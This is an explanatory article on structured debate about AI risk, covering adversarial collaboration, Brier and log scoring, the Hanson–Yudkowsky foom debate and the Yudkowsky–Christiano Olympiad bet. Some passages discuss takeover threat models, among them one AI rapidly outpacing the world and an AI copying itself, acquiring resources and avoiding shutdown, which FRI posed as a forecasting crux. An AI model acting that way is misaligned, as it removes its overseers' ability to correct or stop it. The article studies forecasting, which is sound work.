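# Structured debate between AI research organisations: recording disagreements, making predictions and checking who was right

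## What does it mean to test a disagreement between research organisations?

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will become. They argue mostly in essays, interviews and replies, where neither side has to state what would show it to be wrong. In a structured debate, people or organisations that disagree follow agreed rules and leave a record that others can check later. Since 2008, researchers have tried several forms of structured debate, including public bets, forecasting tournaments, joint lists of predictions and shared experiments.

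In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and studies what makes forecasts accurate, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and arguing with each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports their final estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100. The "concerned" group's median was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions.

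Besides FRI, five organisations recur in these disputes. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research, formerly ARC Evals) tests whether the most advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Epoch AI collects data on trends in AI, such as computing power and benchmark results. The AI Futures Project wrote "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University does policy research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley has long argued that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. AI researchers also use "debate" to mean something different, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

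### The parts of a structured debate

In a complete structured debate, each party first writes down its probabilities without hearing the other's, because people drift towards numbers they have heard and because memory is unreliable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that, after an event had happened, many experts claimed to have given it a higher probability than they had. The forecasts also have to be numbers, because someone who writes that AI "could soon" transform the economy can claim success whatever happens. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) calls such language "vague verbiage". Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), that participants in policy debates on AI assume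 the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say what number they start from.

Next, the two sides exchange arguments. FRI paired each participant with a member of the other group for a call every two weeks, and asked both to summarise the other's view before they looked for questions to test. Having to summarise an opponent's view in front of them makes it harder to argue against a distorted version of it.

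The parties then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a party's view on the larger dispute, so that they don't spend months on a point that would change nobody's mind. One of FRI's candidates was whether METR or a similar body would find, before 2030, that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In many conversations about AI risk, a "crux" is anything that would cause a large change of mind, however unlikely it is to happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call such unlikely events "red flags" and reserve "crux" for questions that matter in expectation, with the size of the change weighted by its probability. They measure this with the value of information (how much a party expects to change its mind once it learns the answer) and the value of discrimination (how much the two parties can expect the answer to narrow the gap between them).

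A crux needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for what will count as yes or no. FRI defined "existential catastrophe" very precisely, as either extinction or a period of at least a million years in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million. Without some such rule, the two groups might have been forecasting different events. When FRI asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

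Such criteria cannot test every part of a disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on podcast conversations about AI risk, sorts disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Careful wording can remove a definitional dispute before forecasting starts, and events can provide evidence about factual and causal premises. Forecasts cannot settle moral premises, such as how much weight to give to future generations.

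The remaining parts are a date and a scoring rule. If a prediction has no date, the party that made it can keep saying it will come true later. The scoring rule has to be fixed in advance because otherwise each side can pick out its successful predictions and claim to have won.

### Where adversarial collaboration comes from

Even with all of this in place, a test may not settle anything between the people who agreed to it. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes learning this from experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They agreed on the experiments but not on the role of attention in the effect they were studying. Kahneman would design a study, get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she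 would explain why it fitted her theory after all. When she finally designed a test of his theory, the result went against him, and he explained it away too.

He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", and he did not attribute it to dishonesty. Explaining an awkward result means adding some complication to the theory, which is hard to think of in advance but much easier once the result is known. So people who reinterpret their theory after seeing the result may be acting in good faith, which is a reason to rely on written commitments rather than on good character.

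Kahneman proposed adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on a test or set of questions and report the outcome together. He meant it to replace what he called "angry science", the critiques and rejoinders in which each side refutes the other's weakest argument. The best-known early case is *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). In the problem at issue, researchers describe Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They ask one group how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers, and another group how many are bank tellers and feminists. The second group tends to give a higher number, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

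Kahneman thought that people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the error came from the word "and", which can also mean "plus", as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He expected the error to disappear with the wording "and are", while Kahneman expected it to stay. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. In the first experiment, the average answers were 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for the "and are" version, as Kahneman had predicted. Each side was then allowed one more study. Hertwig's study removed an unrelated category that participants had been judging alongside the main one, and the error disappeared, with averages of 21.4 and 21.8. Kahneman's study put several such categories back and asked people to begin by ranking them. The error returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8.

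None of the three had expected this pattern, and Hertwig and Kahneman published separate interpretations of it. They agreed, however, that having other categories to compare with makes the error more likely, which neither had set out to test. In an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had used a similar method in 1988, before it had a name.

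The article ends with the hope that the practice will become the norm, and it gives eight rules for anyone who wants to try it. Scholars tempted to write a critique should first consider proposing joint research, with a trusted colleague as arbiter if they disagree deeply. The parties should agree on a first study and name results that would change their minds at least somewhat. They should also say beforehand how they would interpret a result that went against them, and the arbiter should record this to prevent later arguments about what they remember predicting. If they dispute unpublished data, they should replicate it. They should accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive and let each side propose another.

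The other rules deal with conflict between the participants. All the participants sign one article, and where they still disagree they add separate discussions of a fixed length. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one party if the other refuses to cooperate. Everyone works to deadlines, because delays create discord. If the participants can't agree on where to publish, the arbiter decides.

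Tetlock and the behavioural scientist Cory Clark later turned the idea into a standing programme at the University of Pennsylvania, the Adversarial Collaboration Project, which helps scientists with competing views design joint research. *Keep your enemies close* argues that open-science rules impose some discipline but cannot stop scholars from choosing definitions that protect a favoured theory, whereas an opponent who helps design the study can. Tetlock also co-wrote FRI's AI study, which used the same method with forecasting questions instead of a laboratory experiment.

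*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave answers coded as "complicated". Nobody said that the results favoured the other side, and Isch, Tetlock and Clark know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, some only under particular conditions. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who responded came from a project that had reached publication or was close to it, and two of the paper's authors run the programme that promotes the method.

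This would be a poor record if the aim were to convert the participants, but Kahneman expected few of them to change their minds. He argued that onlookers can see whether a theorist is improving a theory or merely making excuses for it, even when the theorist cannot. On that view, the main users of a structured debate are third parties, who need a record they can read without trusting either side's account of the debate.

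### Scoring the forecasts

A psychology experiment may produce a result within months, but disputes about AI often depend on events years away. The parties also tend to disagree about how likely an event is, with one saying 80% and the other 30%. The arithmetic for comparing their forecasts comes from forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these as a way for people, teams or algorithms to compete on equal terms to show who gives the more accurate probabilities.

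Suppose organisation A gives an event an 80% chance of happening by an agreed date, organisation B gives it 30%, and it happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and B scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If they believe p but state q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

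The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a party gave to what happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, A gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 and B gets ln 0.3 = −1.20. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest forecasts, but it treats small probabilities very differently. Suppose one party gives an event a probability of 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A party that had said 0% would score minus infinity. In disputes about rare disasters, the choice of rule can therefore greatly affect the score of a confident sceptic who turns out to be wrong.

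The Bayes factor compares the parties directly by dividing the probability that one party gave to what happened by the probability that the other gave to it, here 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. A reader who had found A's and B's views of AI equally credible should now favour A's by 2.7 to 1, which means a credence of about 73%. Over several independent questions the factors multiply, so five results like this one would give about 135 to 1. But questions about AI are rarely independent. If all five depend on whether progress stays fast, together they may provide little more evidence than one. The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem with its own cruxes, and its summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, says that nobody knows how strongly they are correlated.

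The same arithmetic explains why FRI looked for near-term questions. If 2100 arrives without an existential catastrophe, the sceptics will have given 99.88% to what happened and the concerned group 80%, a Bayes factor of only 1.25 in the sceptics' favour. If the catastrophe does happen, the factor is about 167 in the concerned group's favour, but people may not survive to calculate it. Most of FRI's questions resolve in 2030. FRI leaves open how far accuracy about 2030 should count as evidence about 2100. Past research offers little help because, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of two years or less.

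## What can be learned from a debate that records no predictions?

Nobody can apply these scoring rules to the best-known debate about advanced AI, because its two participants recorded almost no dated predictions. In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the organisation now called MIRI, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of about 700 pages, consists mostly of their posts and a live follow-up debate from 2011. "Foom" is their shorthand for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

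### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, though he thought his argument would survive if the process took two years. By "local" he meant that one AI would get far ahead of everyone else. He reasoned that the processes behind past progress have rarely improved themselves. The better animals that evolution produced did not make it any better at designing animals, and scientists still make discoveries with much the same brains as the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would be improving the system that makes the improvements, so each gain could help it find the next.

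Hanson agreed that machines might speed up growth enormously. He thought past trends were a reason to watch for a transition within the next century, lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow 100 to 1,000 times as fast. But he doubted that one project could keep the gains to itself. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from the huge stock of knowledge and routines it has accumulated, which many developers would build up and share. One project could race ahead only if a few insights into the mind's basic design mattered more than everything else. Even twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

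Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. Douglas Engelbart's team came closest to this in the 1960s. It built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, gives a numerical example. If a team makes its tools 50% better and the tools account for 5% of its performance, the team improves by only 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tools account for half of its performance, the team improves by 25%. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste text, but he could not improve the brains that thought of what to write.

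Both men were describing a future event, and Hanson tried to work out what people should have expected to see before it if Yudkowsky's theory was right. He argued that the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. He thought the evidence fitted badly, because the arrival of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts. Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought to derive such predictions, partly because he was not an economist and partly because the matter seemed much more complicated. According to Sotala, Yudkowsky's main prediction was that an AI's development would not look smooth and gradual.

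In his 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights comparable to Judea Pearl's work on causality, and later said that one or two might be enough for his scenario. Nobody can check either figure, because the two men never agreed on how to count insights. Hanson listed conditions that keep competitors level, such as leaks of information and shared technical standards, but he did not say how much leaking or sharing there would have to be, or by when.

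### Who turned out to be right?

Yudkowsky has claimed more than once that events favoured him. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that the need for accumulated human knowledge would not hold AI back. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content.

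*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, is the fullest attempt to judge who was right. It picks out claims in the book that later events could test, and compares how surprised each man's followers would have been by what happened, which is an informal version of the Bayes factor. Of five claims that were fairly easy to judge, it favours Yudkowsky on two. He had dismissed Cyc, a project to build an AI from a hand-written database of facts, but Hanson considered it promising. Yudkowsky had also expected AI to arrive before whole-brain emulation (a scanned human brain running as software), while Hanson leaned slightly the other way.

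The other three topics went to Hanson. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to find it hard to use each other's learned knowledge or design improvements, but most of the field converged on neural networks, and researchers now routinely reuse both. He had also expected better algorithms to matter much more than computing power, but much of the progress after 2012 depended on rapidly growing computing power. The author concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but would accept anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how the topics are weighted.

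One reason the dispute has continued after the scoring is that people give different weight to different parts of it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, concentrates on brain emulation, and thinks Hanson's position has probably become less relevant since 2008 because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky concentrates on how general the new systems are. The 2023 essay leaves open how important human knowledge is. AlphaGo Zero did without it, but GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written, so the answer depends on which of them better resembles the general AI of the future.

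Some of the claims were also hard to check because they were about what is possible. Yudkowsky estimated in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The 2023 essay counts the enormous computers used in the following years against him. He has since attributed their use to researchers' limitations "rather than a basic fact about computer science". That reply is consistent with his estimate, and no amount of spending on computers could refute an estimate of what is possible.

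People also disagree about what the two men said. In the conversations that MIRI published in 2021, Yudkowsky recalled arguing against Hanson that people can design cars without having a part of the brain for car design, and he cited GPT-3 as vindication. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that searching the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not turn up the argument. Readers complained that the essay gave Hanson predictions he would not have accepted. It had also contrasted Hanson's chance of "doom" (below 1%) with Yudkowsky's (above 99%), until commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky would call some of Hanson's good futures doom. One reader commented that if people still argue about how a prediction resolved after its time has passed, it may have been too vague to test from the start.

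Hanson's slight lead in the essay is therefore weak evidence on the main question. One AI could still pull away from the rest after years in which developers shared designs and bought vast amounts of computing power. Neither man had agreed in advance that Cyc or the sharing of designs would change his mind about whether this would happen.

Finding the cruxes during a debate may not be enough either. After a later debate with Hanson, the podcaster Liron Shapira thought they had identified the cruxes. In *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis*, he explains why he still thinks Hanson is wrong about them and offers better counterarguments than he could think of at the time. Kahneman noticed something very similar in himself and Treisman once they had seen their results.

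### What does an audience vote measure?

The live rematch in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, did end with a result. The motion was that whoever set off an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against, and the moderator declared Hanson's side the winner.

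Hanson's side lost seven votes and won because Yudkowsky's lost thirteen. The largest shift was towards having no opinion. Hanson told the audience that they should be undecided, and he later wrote that people could probably infer little about him from his "win", since contrarians usually win such debates.

The same kind of vote decided a much larger event at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. According to *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. At the start, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. The organiser, Munk Debates (2023), reported that 3% changed their opinions, while the blog Global Nerdy put the opponents' gain at 4%. On either figure the opponents won, although nearly two-thirds of the audience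 still disagreed with them.

A vote like this measures the net change in one audience's stated opinions over one evening. It does not show how many people changed their minds. A net shift of three points to the opponents could mean that three people in a hundred moved to their side, or that twenty did and seventeen went the other way. The vote also favours the side that starts behind, which has fewer supporters to lose and more people to win over.

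The motion was too vague to forecast. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 2% might vote for it, and so might someone who puts it at 60%. Even if the whole audience had come to agree with one side, that would have been evidence about the speakers' persuasiveness and only very weak evidence about AI.

### Debating in public, and debating against oneself

Conjecture, an AI safety company that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, has a standing offer to debate AI risk publicly with people who disagree. Anyone can apply by emailing a proposed topic and platform. The company prefers live streams and gives priority to people with more reach or prominence. It argues that public debate filters out weak arguments and forces people either to stay consistent or to change their beliefs when new evidence arrives.

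One commenter on the offer objected that public debates very rarely converge on the truth, because many claims that sound good on stage fail under careful analysis. The rule about reach gives this objection some support, since the most prominent opponent is often not the best informed. Checking a debater's consistency over time also requires someone to compare what they said in different years. The arguments over the Hanson–Yudkowsky book suggest that this is hard work even with a complete written record. The offer makes more sense as a way to draw attention to the subject. Conjecture had already tried technical discussions between specialists, including one between its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and it wanted a broader conversation as AI risk became a mainstream topic.

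Liv Boeree, a science communicator and former poker player, tried to change the incentives on stage with an "anti-debate". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the policy writer Dean Ball discussed whether governments should start to regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and technology executives. They began with an ordinary debate. As Boeree describes it, each then had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own arguments, and the two then looked for a synthesis or a new solution.

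FRI also had its participants summarise each other's views, but this format goes further by having debaters attack their own case. A debater who has to say where his argument is weakest comes close to naming what would change his mind. Adding a date and a probability could turn that into a forecast, but the format requires neither. Boeree calls the format experimental. Her question was partly about values, so no later event could settle all of it.

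### Recorded conversations

Some of the most useful unscored debates have been long conversations without a winner. Kokotajlo has debated Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. His colleague Eli Lifland has debated Kapoor. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a written reply meant to supplement these debates, identifies the main disagreement as its claim that sometime in the next 2 to 10 years, AI will begin to improve itself recursively and become capable enough to make the other side's calculations about AI's limits irrelevant. The reply gives no probability for that range.

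On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan when he expected the future to start diverging from "AI 2027". Narayanan answered that the world in 2027 would look more or less like the world in 2025, and Kokotajlo agreed. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI companies automate their own research in 2027, but the wider economy does not change much until 2028. We could therefore learn almost nothing about who was right by looking at the economy in 2027. The two sides set out more of this common ground in a joint essay in November 2025.

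The conversation also let the participants correct misreadings within minutes. Narayanan objected to the idea that a million fast copies of an AI would speed things up a million times. Kokotajlo said that his estimates never came close to that, and Narayanan apologised if he had misremembered. Kokotajlo's team had estimated that AI research would go about 25 times as fast once AIs were slightly better than the best human researchers. One method behind this estimate began by asking researchers at AI companies how much their work would slow down with less computing power. AIs that think 30 times as fast as people would be like a company running at 30 times the speed with a thirtieth of the computing power for its experiments, so the team reduced the estimated speed-up.

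His estimate for the rest of the economy was rougher. He started from how long the United States took to convert its factories in the Second World War. He then said that SpaceX seems to make progress about five times as fast as Boeing, so superintelligent managers might beat the best human ones by a factor of three to five. This led him to estimate roughly one year for full automation, instead of twenty. Narayanan replied that a much faster surgeon does not make a hospital much faster, because other steps become the bottleneck. He expected change over decades. He also rejected the premise that AI would become vastly superhuman at most tasks, since good writing, for instance, depends more on taste and knowledge of the world than on speed of computation.

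By the end, listeners could distinguish two disagreements that are easy to confuse: whether superintelligence will arrive soon, and whether it would transform the economy quickly if it did. They could also hear that the two men shared some fears. Narayanan said that if people put AI systems in charge of factories and let them own wealth, "we've already lost", and Kokotajlo largely agreed that a society in that position would already have made serious mistakes. Unlike Narayanan, he expected companies and governments to do it anyway.

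The best argument for debates without forecasts is that two people who can interrupt each other quickly find out whether they are arguing about the same thing, which Hanson and Yudkowsky often failed to do over weeks of blog posts. Finding this out is also useful before anyone writes resolution criteria. A podcast or a live debate in a sold-out hall also reaches people who would never read a report on a forecasting tournament.

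Such conversations can also produce numerical estimates. In a four-hour podcast in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, discussed when annual economic growth in the United States would exceed 5%, presumably because of AI. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years and Erdil's was about 30 to 35, although they had access to the same data. Much of the difference came from how they interpreted the failures of AI models at the time. For example, when models were given a game in which searching for a password cost more on average than the reward for finding it, they played anyway and lost money. Erdil thought such failures showed that AI lacked basic abilities to plan and act, which might take decades to develop. Barnett thought more computing power and better training might fix them within years.

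Erdil also said he had come to expect an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely in about 30 years, down from about 40. AI had improved at mathematics faster than he had expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster too.

These medians are closer to a scoreable forecast than anything in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, because they refer to a published statistic. Barnett's implies at least a 50% chance that growth will pass 5% by 2040, and Erdil's implies less than 50%. But nobody could calculate a Bayes factor without knowing how much less. Growth would also need to stay above 5% for several years in a row, since a rebound from a recession can push it that high for a single year.

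| Format | Example | What it leaves behind | Can it be scored later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of blog posts | Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Full arguments in writing | Only by inferring predictions afterwards |
| Stage debate with votes | Jane Street, 2011; Munk Debate, 2023 | The audience's opinion before and after | No |
| Open offer of debate | Conjecture | Recordings of public arguments | Only if a debater volunteers a forecast |
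| Anti-debate | Kokotajlo and Ball | Each side's account of the other's case and of its own weak points | Not without added forecasts |
| Recorded conversation between opponents | Kokotajlo and Narayanan, 2025 | Corrected misreadings and rough estimates of speed | Partly |
| Recorded conversation between colleagues | Erdil and Barnett, 2025 | Medians for a measurable threshold | Partly, and only after many years |

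## What did the Yudkowsky–Christiano bet settle?

Yudkowsky later made a dated forecast against a different opponent, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In late 2021 MIRI published a series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and several people who disagreed with him. He and Christiano discussed the speed of AI progress between September and November, and eventually found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is an annual contest in which school students have four and a half hours to solve three hard problems on each of two days. Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was about twice as likely as Christiano did. They staked only their credibility on the bet, which Yudkowsky won in July 2025.

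### Smooth or sudden

Their larger dispute was about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human abilities to far beyond them. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in one year. At the 3–4% annual growth he cited in 2021, doubling takes about 20 years. On his view, people would see the economy speed up enormously before anyone built an AI that could take over the world.

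Christiano reasoned that developers build slightly worse versions of a technology before they build the best one. If an AI could improve itself enough to take over in a day, then years earlier someone would have had a system that could do it in a month. He also expected investors to notice how valuable AI was becoming and spend trillions of dollars on it. He thought nobody could easily get far ahead of such a crowded field with one clever idea.

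Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He accepted that weaker systems would come first, but he did not think their effects would be only a little weaker. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain machinery but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. He also thought that regulation would keep early AI from doing much for the economy. For example, a company can design a vaccine in a day but then needs years to get permission to sell it.

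Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science. AI companies try to make every version of their systems useful, so he expected their usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky still thought the comparison showed that a small change in design can make a mind far more general. They did not resolve this, but Christiano agreed that his view depended on world-changing AI coming out of mainstream research, with more work behind it than language models had in 2021. Yudkowsky thought it could come from an area that most investors had ignored.

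### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky often said that events such as AlphaGo had surprised people with views like Christiano's. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky could claim this only if he made predictions in advance, and offered to bet on almost anything related to AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet about Codex, a new OpenAI model that wrote computer code. Christiano guessed that it would quickly be worth somewhat less than $10 million a year and that its value would then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might have bet on "literally anything else but that" against a precise forecast, but Christiano wanted a threshold with one of them on each side. This was hard to find because Christiano was confident only that Codex's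 value would not jump, not that it would make money.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed about machine translation. Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano thought he probably could, at about the quality of a good bilingual typist, and both expected the machine translation business to earn little. Christiano also predicted that the chip maker Nvidia would do worse than other companies that stood to gain from AI, because competitors would force down its prices. Yudkowsky had no view on that, so Christiano would have been betting against the stock market rather than against him.

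In November Yudkowsky thought he might have found a counterexample to Christiano's theory. A system called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from about two hours of play, and one estimate was that an earlier DeepMind system would have needed four times as much. Christiano said that few people had worked on this problem, and that gains of four times, two times and four times in successive years would not be shocking in such a field, though he suspected that the true gain was larger and might be somewhat surprising. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had already tried hard to do the same thing and failed. His explanation may well be right, but he gave it after seeing the result, as Kahneman and Treisman had done with their experiments, and he said himself that he would rather make predictions in advance.

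Economic growth looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth in a year, if clearly caused by AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano later gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of such growth before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win this bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Christiano suggested paying him once the end looked close enough to rule out four more years of growth, and admitted that this was "kind of unsatisfying".

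Yudkowsky's theory made strong predictions only about the very end. He said the future before that is unpredictable, with rare exceptions. Someone who spreads his probabilities widely loses a little credit each time something ordinary happens and gains a lot when something strange does. Christiano estimated that, if he was right, Yudkowsky would lose 10–20% of his remaining credit on each question. One such loss proves almost nothing, but ten independent ones would leave Yudkowsky with between 11% and 35% of his original credit. They never drew up a long list of ordinary questions, which might have tested the two views better than one exciting question.

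### The terms

The Olympiad came up because Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if AI won gold in 2024. Someone pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave it about an 8% chance of happening by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled this to "at least 16%" and said he would have to look into it before going higher.

Christiano at first put the probability of a gold medal at 4%. He then looked up old problems and medal thresholds, and realised that a machine could get lucky. Contestants sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, some problems are much easier for computers than for people, and AI developers would have several chances. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem, which he thought was closer to what is difficult for machines.

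In February 2022 Christiano set out both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. To avoid later arguments about which problem that was, he chose problem 6 in advance, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem, so the bet covered only the gold medal.

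### How much credit was at stake?

Christiano suggested that a gold medal should earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two. This is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities the two men gave to that outcome (0.16 / 0.08). Someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight and Christiano one-third. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is worth about 0.13 bits.

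The payoffs were unequal because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8% was right, Christiano could expect about 0.04 bits. So onlookers would have waited nearly four years and learned almost nothing from the outcome both men expected.

The forecast of "at least 16%" was also awkward to score. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if he won, and asked him to state a higher probability beforehand, so that he would also lose more if he was wrong. Yudkowsky did not, and Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

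One commenter thought that even a factor of two was far too large an update, particularly as neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. The commenter would have updated by a factor of about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano did, and would have given Yudkowsky more credit for a medal in 2022 than for one in 2025. Christiano replied that his numbers followed from treating the two men as bettors who stake their credibility, but he accepted that their views were not especially careful and that not updating much would be reasonable. He moved the advice about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote.

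The commenter was probably right, even though Christiano's arithmetic is correct, because the factor of two applies only to this question. Concluding that Yudkowsky is also more reliable about AI in general requires assuming that his 16% came from the same understanding as his other views, but he got it by doubling a number from a website.

### What happened in 2025

Google DeepMind came close in July 2024. Its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for silver, although they needed more time than contestants get. They solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. But neither system solved problem 3, which Christiano's rule picked that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

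On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later. Both systems scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold, and both failed on problem 6. Christiano had doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system did, but this could not count in his favour against Yudkowsky.

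The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into results that companies report themselves. He pointed out that a student who can't reliably win bronze might reliably win gold with several days per problem, or with teammates and a leader who submits only the best answer. OpenAI chose three former medallists to grade its solutions, but the Olympiad's official graders marked Google's, so the bet did not depend on OpenAI's claim.

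Christiano had also prepared for such arguments. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, were using a market called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Some traders disagreed about whether a new model could still succeed by solving the 2024 problems. Yudkowsky had written about "technical capability existing by end of 2025", which might allow it, but Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest, with an AI built before it. He also said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would give no partial credit. After the announcements he confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved to yes.

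Yudkowsky won with a Brier score of 0.71 to Christiano's 0.85 (lower is better), but both did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Several people who commented on the bet in 2022 had expected both forecasts to do badly. One of them thought most people working in deep learning would put the chance of a gold medal above 16%, and Christiano said he was uneasy that his own position might be the unusual one.

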